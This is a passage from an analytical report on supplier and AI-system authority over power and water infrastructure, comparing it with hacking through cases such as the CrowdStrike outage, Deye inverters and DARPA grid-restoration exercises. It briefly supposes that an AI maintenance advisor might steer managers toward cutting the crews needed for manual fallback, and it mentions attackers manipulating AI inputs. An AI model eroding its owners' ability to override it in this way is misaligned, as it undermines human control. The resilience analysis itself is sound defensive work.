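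DNV also compared hacking with the abuse of permission. It scored each threat from 1 to 5 for impact, ease and likelihood, and multiplied the scores:

| How someone gains control of the inverters | Impact | Ease | Likelihood | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacks an installer or other third party | 2 | 4 | 4 | 32 |
| Hacks the manufacturer | 4 | 3 | 3 | 36 |
| Hacks the manufacturer and alters its software | 5 | 2 | 3 | 30 |
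| Uses the manufacturer's own access, with its cooperation | 5 | 5 | 1 | 25 |

DNV judged that a manufacturer's cooperation would make an attack trivially easy, but gave this scenario the lowest likelihood because it has no precedent and the victim might treat it as a declaration of war. Intrusion therefore scores slightly higher overall. The difference is too small to settle premise 4, since DNV treats all four totals as the same level of risk, and multiplying rough scores produces only a rough ranking. But DNV scored the ease of an attack separately from its likelihood, and premise 4 does not distinguish the two. By those scores, granted authority gives its holder a better means of attack, although hackers are more likely to attack.

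### Ready access and trusted commands

A supplier avoids most of the slow, secret preparation that Maschmeyer thinks limits cyber operations. It already knows the equipment and is connected to it every day, and the owner's security software is set up to let its commands through.

A mistake by the American security company CrowdStrike showed how many computers such a connection can affect. Customers allow CrowdStrike to send frequent updates to protective software on their Windows computers. On 19 July 2024, it sent an update with 21 input fields to software that expected 20, which made the computers crash, according to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million devices, according to a Microsoft estimate reported by The Record. This was less than 1% of all Windows machines.

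Customers could limit this authority by staying one or two versions behind CrowdStrike's newest software, which would normally protect them from a faulty release. But the setting did not cover the kind of rapid update that failed. CrowdStrike gave customers more control over those updates afterwards. An owner that carefully restricts one of its supplier's connections may likewise overlook another.

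Withdrawing the update protected computers that had not yet received it but did not fix those that had crashed. Forrester analyst Andras Cser told TechRepublic that administrators had to attach a keyboard to each affected machine, start it in a restricted mode, delete the update and restart. Some could not get the encryption keys they needed. CrowdStrike introduced automated repair methods on 22 July. More than 97% of its Windows software was back online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July, with the remaining gap within normal weekly variation. These are the company's own figures for connected computers, and they don't measure how many customers' businesses had recovered.

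The recovery depended on having enough people. At 15 minutes each, 8.5 million manual repairs would have taken more than 2 million hours. The recovery took days instead of months because many organisations worked in parallel, some restarts needed no special skill and automated methods did part of the work. A utility with two qualified crews could not spread the work this way.

The accident is strong evidence that a supplier's mistake can do more widespread damage than most intrusions, but it is weaker evidence about a deliberate attack. CrowdStrike quickly found and withdrew the faulty update and helped customers with repairs, whereas a hostile supplier could have hidden the cause and refused to help. DNV says malicious software in an inverter might wait for a certain date or grid condition before acting. Penetration tests would probably miss it. A full review of the code is often impractical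 because the maker would have to reveal its trade secrets and reviewers would have to repeat the work after every update.

Trusted commands leave records. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise owners to log an AI system's decisions under its own identity, separate from those of people and other machines. Investigators could then tell whether the AI system or an operator changed a setting. The log helps with repairs and makes it harder for a supplier to deny responsibility, but it does not stop a command that takes effect at once.

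### Whether the owner would believe the threat

A supplier attempting extortion could prove its ability more easily than a hacker could, because the owner gave it the access and knows what it can do. The supplier need not demonstrate an attack. Gartzke saw the need to do so as a basic problem for hackers, since a demonstration reveals a weakness. The supplier can also state a demand under its own name and credibly promise to restore normal service, because it would then resume earning money from the contract.

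In the earlier bargaining example, conceding to the intruder made an outage only 20 percentage points less likely, so the outage had to last about 222 hours for the owner to concede. If the owner thinks a supplier is 90% likely to cause an outage when it refuses and 5% likely when it concedes, about 52 hours are enough. The average wait in the 60-site example is 62 hours, which is long enough for the supplier to coerce the owner but too short for the intruder to do so.

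But a supplier is also vulnerable because the victim knows who it is. Courts and governments can reach its contracts, staff and bank accounts, and its other customers would probably leave. If the owner puts the chance that the supplier would carry out the threat at only 20%, and the chance of an outage after conceding still at 5%, the outage has to last about 296 hours, which is longer than for the intruder. This is probably the more realistic case for an ordinary company with much to lose. A supplier that answers to a hostile government might worry less about losing customers, especially if war seemed close.

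A supplier could also demand much less than a government would, such as a price increase or a longer contract. Either might cost the owner little compared with an outage, so the supplier would need less leverage. It could make the threat politely, as part of a negotiation, and perhaps nobody would call it coercion.

### Influence over crews and recovery plans

In practice, the supplier's software might help determine the number of crews, which the example has so far treated as outside the supplier's control. An AI system that predicts failures can recommend to managers which inspections to skip, how many technicians to keep and which spare parts to stock, even if it cannot operate a breaker.

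CISA and ASD's ACSC illustrate their advice with a fictional company that buys a read-only AI system to predict generator failures. The company wants the system to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. These are sensible aims, but the company might reach them partly by employing fewer people.

The 60-site company could lose its manual fallback in a few such steps. If it goes from 12 crews to 6, an outage lasts 10 hours instead of 5. If the remaining crews get less practice and take two hours per site, the outage lasts 20 hours. With only 2 crews at that speed, it lasts 60 hours, and if they slow to four hours per site, it lasts 120. Each decision might save money, and managers might see no harm in it until the next large outage.

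An intruder would find this hard to imitate. Hackers could falsify maintenance data, but they would have to stay hidden for years while managers acted on the results. A trusted supplier can give the same advice openly. This is probably the most distinctive advantage of granted authority, and it fits Carlsmith's expectation that people will willingly give capable AI systems real influence.

This advantage also has the least evidence behind it. The example shows how advice could weaken a utility, but not that any supplier or AI system has tried to do this. Managers can also guard against it fairly easily by setting a minimum number of crews based on how fast the utility must restore power after an attack, and by not letting the supplier's software change that number.

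### The threat to stop working

If a supplier does work that nobody else can do, it can threaten to stop, so it may not need to send a harmful command.

Suppose the 60 sites are pumping stations run by a supplier's software. If the software is withdrawn, staff have to spend half an hour at each station every four hours, as in the earlier water example. This takes 8 crews always on duty. With only 2, the company can look after 16 stations, and the other 44 stop or run unattended. The shortage lasts until the company hires more people or finds another system, which could easily take weeks. By contrast, if an attack leaves the equipment in working order, the disruption normally ends when crews have visited the last site.

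This threat works only if the equipment needs the supplier day to day. Like the Polish wind and solar farms, a pump with a good local controller might keep running without its remote connection, perhaps for months. The threat is strongest where software must constantly make decisions that the owner's staff no longer understand.

Something like this happened on a small scale in 2024, when some inverters made by Deye, a Chinese manufacturer, stopped working in the United States and displayed an error message telling owners to contact their dealer, according to heise online's *Photovoltaics*. Deye did not sell its inverters in the country, and it said that its contracts barred distributors from selling models there that lacked American safety certification. The message referred to Sol-Ark, which sells inverters there that contain Deye's hardware and software.

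The companies disagreed about who was responsible, and outsiders about how it happened. Deye told heise online that it had not controlled the inverters remotely. It said the inverters regularly check their own authorization, and that this check had triggered the message without human involvement. It also said that only "a few" were affected. Sol-Ark said it had no control over Deye's actions. The BornCity blog post *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan* interpreted Sol-Ark's statement to mean that Deye had shut the inverters down over the internet, and that only units without a connection would keep working. Deye said that no other region was affected.

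The dispute matters to anyone who hopes to limit a supplier's power by disconnecting its devices. If BornCity is right, owners who kept their inverters offline were safe. If an inverter can stop on its own, as Deye's account suggests, disconnecting it might not help, and could make things worse if the check needs a response from the maker. Buyers would then have to find out about the mechanism before purchase.

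Deye had little leverage over anyone in this case. It made no public demand, affected owners with a grid connection could still get power, and Sol-Ark offered them equivalent inverters at a reduced price until the end of the year. The offer also shows that a supplier's threat to stop working is much weaker if another supplier can take over, although a household can replace one inverter far more quickly than a utility can replace the software that runs its grid.

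### Whether the owner can take the authority back

An owner can end a supplier's legitimate access by closing its account, which is usually a strong argument against premise 4. An honest supplier will accept the loss of access, while intruders keep looking for new ways in after a company locks them out.

But cancelling helps only if the owner can manage afterwards. A utility that removes an intruder gets its system back, while one that removes a supplier doing essential work causes the loss the supplier threatened. The 60-site company would have the same right to cancel with 2 crews as with 12, but it could use that right at once only with 12. With 2, it would first have to hire people or buy another system.

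Europe is now finding out how long this can take. PV Tech's *EU bans funding for energy projects using Chinese inverters* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the European Commission barred EU funding for energy projects that use inverters from China and three other countries it considers high-risk. RTVI's *ЕС считает, что Китай может отключить свет в Западной Европе* (2026) reports that suppliers already involved in EU-funded projects could ask for an exemption, with decisions due by 1 November, and that China threatened to retaliate.

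The policy was still changing in September, when a draft suggested that the EU might restrict individual suppliers instead of whole countries, according to *EU inverter restrictions could shift from countries to individual high-risk suppliers* (2026). Euronews' *EU rejects calls to delay phase-out of Chinese power inverters* (2026) reported that the Commission also turned down requests that month to postpone the phase-out of Chinese inverters.

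A ban on funding affects new installations but does not remove a manufacturer's access to inverters already on roofs. DW reports that a handful of Chinese makers have supplied the hardware for more than 220 gigawatts of Europe's solar capacity. European factories can make just over 100 gigawatts of inverters a year, by the manufacturing council's count, and Europe has been installing more than 60 gigawatts of new solar a year. If the factories ran at full capacity, exported nothing and used the remaining 40 gigawatts for replacements, they would need about five and a half years to replace the Chinese hardware.

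Blocking remote access would be quicker than replacing the hardware. SolarPower Europe recommends that the EU stop companies outside trusted jurisdictions from controlling large numbers of devices, including indirectly through software updates. Lithuania is exploring a way to do this by asking high-risk manufacturers to leave remote maintenance and updates to a third party. The third party would then hold the authority, so the country would still depend on a company with wide access, though one subject to its own courts.

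Such a block has to cover every connection. In a 2025 report carried by TechCentral, Reuters said American experts had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese inverters, and that these devices could bypass a firewall. Reuters relied on two unnamed people and could not establish how many inverters the experts had examined. DNV had looked for back doors in its own tests and found no direct evidence of a deliberate one. It noted that makers often add a second connection, such as a cellular one, for reliability, and may document it poorly.

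It is also unclear who should do the blocking. Rooftop systems make up about 65% of Europe's solar capacity, and most belong to households and small businesses. Ryan Davidson, who led DNV's study, told pv Europe that responsibility and liability are not clearly defined for small installations. A utility can close a supplier's account in its own control room, but it may have no right to disconnect a homeowner's inverter from the internet.

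### Whether an intruder can capture the authority

Much of the difference between intrusion and granted authority disappears when hackers steal a supplier's access. Solar companies are a large target. *60 Hurts per Second*, by the security company Bitdefender, describes flaws in the online platforms of Solarman and Deye, which are used to manage solar plants with a combined capacity of 195 gigawatts, about a fifth of the world's solar output. The flaws in Solarman's platform would have let someone take over any account, SolarPower Europe reports.

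The researchers did not shut anything down, so their work shows how much access an attacker might have gained but not how much harm would have followed. People known to have stolen solar credentials have done far less with them. A pro-Russian group stole the credentials for 22 client sites in Lithuania and posted them online, but did not use them for a further attack. To sell more electricity, solar customers in Romania used installers' credentials in 2023 to turn off a function that let the utility reduce their output when the voltage was too high.

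Intruders may also be able to exploit the authority an owner has given to an AI system. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that attackers can manipulate an AI system's data or inputs to make it produce wrong results or bypass safety measures. An intruder could then influence equipment through a system the owner trusts, without getting permission to control the equipment directly. Intruders have more to gain from this when the owner lets the system do more.

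A government might also gain use of a supplier's access without hacking anyone. SolarPower Europe points to China's National Intelligence Law, which requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work. If a government used a supplier's access this way, every command would come from an authorized account, even though the owner and perhaps most of the supplier's staff had not agreed to the attack. Whether this counts as intrusion or granted authority makes little difference to the crews who have to restore the power.

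An intruder who steals a supplier's access can reach the same systems and issue the same trusted commands, but doesn't gain years of influence over staffing and can't credibly promise to resume normal service. The owner can also still turn to the supplier for help, because the supplier has strong reasons to lock the hackers out, send engineers and provide clean software. If the supplier is the adversary, the owner has to recover without the people who know the system best. If they are also the only people who can run it, granted authority is more dangerous than a break-in with the same access. But if the owner has kept its own crews or a spare controller, a break-in may well be more dangerous, because hackers are more likely to attack and have less to lose.

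## How operators keep and test the ability to run by hand

Keeping qualified crews or a spare controller costs money every year, but the attack that would justify the expense may never come. Governments have begun to press operators to prepare anyway, mainly through CI Fortify, a set of planning goals that Australia published in 2025 and the United States adapted in 2026.

### Three months without outside connections

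On 13 October, the Australian Signals Directorate (2025) set operators the goals of being able to keep critical services going through three months of isolation and to rebuild their vital systems completely. Rebuilding matters if operators disconnect too late, for example after attackers have already planted something.

The three-month period is meant to make companies plan, not to predict how long an attack would last. Heidi Hutchison, a senior official at the directorate, said in iTnews' *ASD to critical infrastructure ops* that a company might disconnect its billing system for a week or two without much harm, but three months would affect the business.

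CISA announced an American programme with the same name but harsher assumptions on 5 May 2026. It tells operators to assume that telephone, internet and supplier connections will be unreliable in a conflict and that attackers already have some access to the control network, Cybersecurity Dive reports. CISA wants operators to plan for "weeks to months" of isolated operation, and to practise replacing equipment or switching to manual operation in case isolation fails.

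On 28 July the two countries' agencies published detailed joint advice with the FBI and the cyber agencies of Britain, Canada and New Zealand (listed in the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on isolating vital systems*). Attackers had struck Minnesota's water systems over the previous two days, but the advice followed a year of consultation with industry, so the timing was probably a coincidence.

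### From critical customers to a disconnected network

The joint advice by the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners covers both the systems an operator needs and the customers it must keep supplying. A power company identifies the customers that matter most in a crisis, such as military sites and lifeline services, and sets a target in megawatts, and can then work out the smallest set of systems that will meet it. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, told reporters that energy utilities can choose which customers to supply when capacity is short, but that water systems are not designed to work that way. A water utility may therefore have to keep much more of its network running.

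Next, staff record every connection between the vital systems and anything else, including office networks, cloud services, other utilities and suppliers' remote access. They then build isolation points, where they can break those connections. The agencies want physical separation, so that vital systems share no switches, routers or servers with other systems. Many networks are divided only by settings in shared equipment, which the agencies regard as a stopgap because an intruder who controls the equipment can change the settings.

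Disconnecting control systems from the office network can itself stop a plant. A control computer may get the time from a server on the office network, check passwords against the office directory or keep its backups on office storage, and nobody may notice the dependency until it fails. The agencies advise operators to provide these services inside the boundary. They also recommend testing the isolation of all vital systems together, because a test of one system may miss something it needs from another.

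Recovery can have hidden dependencies too. CISA advises operators to look for repair procedures that need a licensing server or a business network, according to Crowell & Moring's *CISA’s “CI Fortify” Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026). According to the joint advice, operators will also compete for the same suppliers, fuel, chemicals and incident responders during a crisis.

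Operators should disconnect in stages. In the agencies' example, a fictional transmission company first blocks staff logins from home, then from its own offices. It then cuts the links between its control and business networks, the less important links to other utilities, and finally everything else. The company decides beforehand what will trigger each stage. Hutchison called full isolation "probably the last measure of resilience".

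A distributor with hundreds of substations may not be able to go that far, because it needs a telephone company's lines to reach them. If those lines fail, it has to go back to sending crews to the substations. The agencies recommend dedicated fibre where possible, strong encryption on shared lines and an emergency plan in case the shared lines are lost.

Long isolation also creates risks. Software goes without security updates, outside specialists can no longer see the systems, and staff have to carry data in on portable drives that may be infected.

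### What isolation leaves to the staff

Isolation leaves the automation running, so an operator could meet the three-month goal even if no one on its staff could run a pump by hand. Most of the manual work the Australian agency expects arises where data used to cross the boundary. For example, an employee might have to phone another company with a delivery schedule or copy out meter readings for the billing department.

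The goal of rebuilding is closer to manual fallback. The agency advises operators to keep tested, offline copies of firmware and settings, store spare equipment where crews can reach it quickly, and decide on a minimum operating state, which may involve manual processes. The smaller Polish heat and power plant recovered in much the same way, using good backups.

Isolation could also weaken a supplier's hold over an owner. A company that can manage without its supplier's connection for three months can close the supplier's account and use that time to find a replacement. This works less well if the supplier has already put harmful code in the equipment. Reloading a backup would not help either, because even a clean copy of the program comes from the hostile supplier. The owner would then need a simple controller from someone else, or people who can do the work by hand.

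### Who has to comply, and who pays

CI Fortify is advice in both Australia and the United States. The Australian Signals Directorate is not a regulator, and Hutchison said the Department of Home Affairs would decide whether to make any of the advice mandatory. CISA cannot compel operators to take part, although regulators and insurers may turn parts of the advice into enforceable requirements, according to ComplexDiscovery's *CISA’s CI Fortify rewrites the disconnection playbook for critical infrastructure*. Crowell & Moring, a law firm that sells advice on the subject, expects CI Fortify to come up in insurance disputes and lawsuits after an attack.

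CISA has begun assessing a few operators in a pilot phase. Its regional offices are supposed to play a key role, but they have lost many staff to layoffs, retirements and forced relocations.

Richard Forno, a cybersecurity specialist at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, says companies are "in many cases, not going to spend the money" on the resources they would need on standby. The objection is strongest for small utilities. More than 97% of American public water systems serve fewer than 10,000 customers, and many have almost no computer or security staff, according to the Cyber Readiness Institute. Public money is also limited. New York offered $2.5 million in grants to smaller utilities across the state when it adopted cybersecurity rules for water systems in March 2026.

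The 60-site distributor from the previous section shows why a company might refuse to pay for extra crews even if the public would gain from them. Keeping 12 qualified crews instead of 2, at $250,000 per crew, would cost it an extra $2.5 million a year. After an attack on all 60 sites, the extra crews would cut the average wait for power from 62 hours to 3. With 225,000 customers and a loss of $10 per customer-hour, that would save about $133 million per attack. The crews are worth the money to society if such an attack is likely to happen more than once in 53 years.

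The company's own loss is far smaller. If it forgoes 15 cents of profit for each customer-hour without power, the extra crews save it about $2 million per attack. That is less than they cost in a year, so the company would lose money on them even if it were attacked every year. The real gap is probably narrower, since the crews would do other useful work and a long blackout could bring lawsuits and fines. Advice alone is unlikely to close it, but a regulator could require a minimum number of crews and let the company recover the cost through its prices.

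A binding rule also needs someone to enforce it, as Chile's largely unmet requirement for yearly SCADA tests showed.

Publicly funded research, such as the pilot programme proposed in the American bill on manual and analogue backups, could spread some of the cost. One laboratory can test a simple isolating device for every utility, which should be cheaper than separate tests by each. Each utility would still have to pay to install the device and train people to use it.

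### Danish companies that cut themselves off in 2023

Several Danish utilities had to disconnect at short notice during cyberattacks in May 2023. On 11 May attackers tried to exploit a flaw in the firewalls of 16 energy companies and took control of 11 of them, according to Industrial Cyber's *SektorCERT reports cyber attack against Danish critical infrastructure*. SektorCERT, the Danish utilities' cybersecurity centre, worked through the night with the companies and their suppliers to secure all 11. A second wave began on 22 May and brought the total to 22 companies. The attackers reached industrial control systems at some of them, and several companies disconnected, going into what SektorCERT called "island mode".

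Journalists disagreed about what that meant. The Record's *Nearly two dozen Danish energy companies hacked through firewall bug in May* reports that the companies had to disconnect from the main electric grid. DK Havenergi, a Danish energy news site, says that they disconnected their IT systems and ran their facilities manually. DK Havenergi's account is more likely, because the attackers came in over the internet and leaving the electric grid would not have kept them out. The trade association Green Power Denmark also said the attack threatened heat and water as well as electricity. Help Net Security's *Danish energy sector hit by a wave of coordinated cyberattacks* repeats the grid explanation, but also reports that one company entered island mode when it disconnected from the internet.

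The difference matters because balancing a small electrical island is much harder than unplugging a network. On the Danish reading, the episode is good evidence that utilities can disconnect quickly and work by hand without the public noticing, but weak evidence that they could do so for three months, since Industrial Cyber's account of SektorCERT's report omits how long the isolation lasted and how many staff were involved. The defenders also stopped the attackers before they damaged anything, so staff took over equipment that still worked.

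### Rebuilding a grid on Plum Island

The most demanding public tests used a small, purpose-built grid. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the RADICS programme to develop tools for restarting a grid while hackers were still attacking it. The programme held seven exercises, according to DARPA's *Technologies to Rapidly Restore the Electrical Grid after Cyberattack Come Online* (2021). The first two were in laboratories, and later ones used Plum Island, a government research site off Long Island, where engineers could isolate live power lines from the public grid.

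The fourth exercise, in November 2018, lasted seven days and involved more than 100 people. Its scenario began a month into a blackout, with the batteries at power plants and substations already flat. Grid operators from real utilities ran two fictional companies and had to supply power to one building that the energy secretary had declared critical. They started from a diesel generator and extended power from substation to substation while a team of hackers worked against them.

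One of the companies first restored power to the building by hand. Its staff assumed they could not trust the computers, so they sent workers out to flip the switches (Sobczak 2018, *Grid planners put 'black start' technology to the test*). Keeping the power on was harder. Some of the 40 or 50 breakers were compromised, and a data-wiping attack later forced the teams to rebuild much of their network configuration (CyberScoop, *Mock grid, real threats*). One company lost power on the sixth day, but the operators had the building running again by the end of the seventh.

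That result is weak evidence of how a real utility would fare, because the organisers adjusted the difficulty as they went. If the defenders did well, the hackers attacked harder, so the operators were almost certain to succeed narrowly, according to Defense One's *Pentagon Researchers Test 'Worst-Case Scenario' Attack on US Power Grid* (2018). DARPA wanted to find the limits of its tools. The island is also only about the size of New York's Central Park, so the exercise did not test the long drives that would slow crews on a real grid.

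The delays are more informative, because a plan that lists "specialist support" would not show them. Researchers spent a whole day investigating a suspected attack that turned out to be an anomaly in the grid. Rain grounded a balloon designed to detect where power was flowing. When a tool needed its makers' attention, the makers had to wait an hour or two for the ferry. Walter Weiss, who led the programme, thought the equivalent delay in a real blackout could be days, because too few experts would be travelling between too many sites.

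Realistic conditions also exposed faults in the tools. Tim Yardley, who led the work on the test grid, said some developers had made assumptions that probably would not hold in a real restoration, according to the Information Trust Institute's *Illinois Principal Research Scientist examines power grid restoration*.

By the final exercise, in October 2020, volunteers from utilities and the National Guard were operating the tools themselves. DARPA still listed restoration without SCADA or an energy management system as unfinished work, because engineers could spend weeks building models of tens of thousands of points on the grid by hand. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had developed a prototype that could build such models in seconds or minutes on an ordinary laptop. Such software strengthens manual fallback if a clean copy and reasonably current grid data are available offline.

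### GridEx and what participation proves

Far more organisations take part in GridEx, which E-ISAC runs every two years. More than 370 joined the eighth exercise on 18 and 19 November 2025, 48% more than in 2023, the American Public Power Association reports. Participation by small and medium-sized organisations rose by 70%, according to SecurityWeek. Participants across the continent worked through the same scenario at the same time. The scenario included a sporting event, drones and military threats, according to RTO Insider's *GridEx VIII Highlighted Areas for Improvement* (2026). A separate tabletop exercise followed on 20 November.

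GridEx tests whether hundreds of organisations can coordinate during the same emergency, which Plum Island could not test. After the 2023 exercise, the organisers recommended that the industry work out how to keep the grid reliable through a long loss of market systems or data, according to the American Public Power Association. The report on the 2025 exercise came out on 2 March 2026, and the next exercise is due in 2027.

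GridEx tests emergency plans and protocols, so taking part is not evidence that an organisation's crews can close a breaker without SCADA. The growth in participation shows that more utilities are thinking about the problem, but not how many could restore power faster than they could in 2023.

### Five measures of real fallback

No single number captures manual fallback, but an operator could learn a good deal from five:

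| Measure | What to record | How a plan or tabletop exercise can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sites operable locally | Sites where a crew has worked the equipment with remote control and the local computer disconnected | The drawing shows a switch, but the switch is stuck or works only through the computer |
| Qualified crews per site | Crews that turn up when called without warning at night | The roster includes people with two emergency jobs, or contractors whom neighbouring utilities also expect to use |
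| Hours of backup power | How long batteries and generators carry the real load | The rated figure assumes healthy batteries and a generator that starts |
| Time since the last live drill | Days since crews last restored equipment by hand without SCADA | A discussion in a meeting room counts as a drill |
| Longest period without the automated controller | Days of continuous service, with a note of what was switched off | The company counts time spent isolated, although its controllers were still running |

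Backup power can fall far short of its rating, as Transelec's did when it failed in Chile. How long an operator can run by hand is the easiest measure to overstate. Childersburg, Alabama, reportedly ran its water system for two weeks without SCADA, which is a much stronger result than two weeks without an internet connection. A short drill can also mislead, because it ends before staff are exhausted or supplies run low.

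Small errors in several planning assumptions can add up to a large one. Suppose the 60-site company plans for 12 crews, one-hour visits and eight-hour batteries, which would let it finish in 5 hours with 3 to spare. In a live drill, only 9 crews arrive, each visit takes an hour and a half, and the batteries last 5 hours. The crews need 10.5 hours to visit every site, and they finish only 27 before the batteries fail. A tabletop exercise might have examined each assumption separately and found it reasonable.

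Live drills need not be expensive. At $50 per worker-hour, an eight-hour drill for 12 two-person crews costs $9,600 in wages, a tiny fraction of the cost of employing them. The greater worry is that a drill will accidentally cause an outage. A utility can reduce that risk by practising on a substation whose customers it can supply through another line.

An operator can also test a random sample of sites. If a tenth of its local switches did not work, 30 randomly chosen switches would all pass only about 4% of the time. Thirty successes would therefore be fairly strong evidence that at least nine in ten work. The sample has to be random because managers who choose the sites may pick those that crews already know well.

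Deciding how much of this to publish is harder. A list of substations without local controls would help an attacker choose targets. But an attacker who knows that crews restored a sample of sites in a few hours has less reason to expect a threat to succeed. A utility could publish the overall recovery time from its latest live drill and give the site-by-site results only to its regulator.
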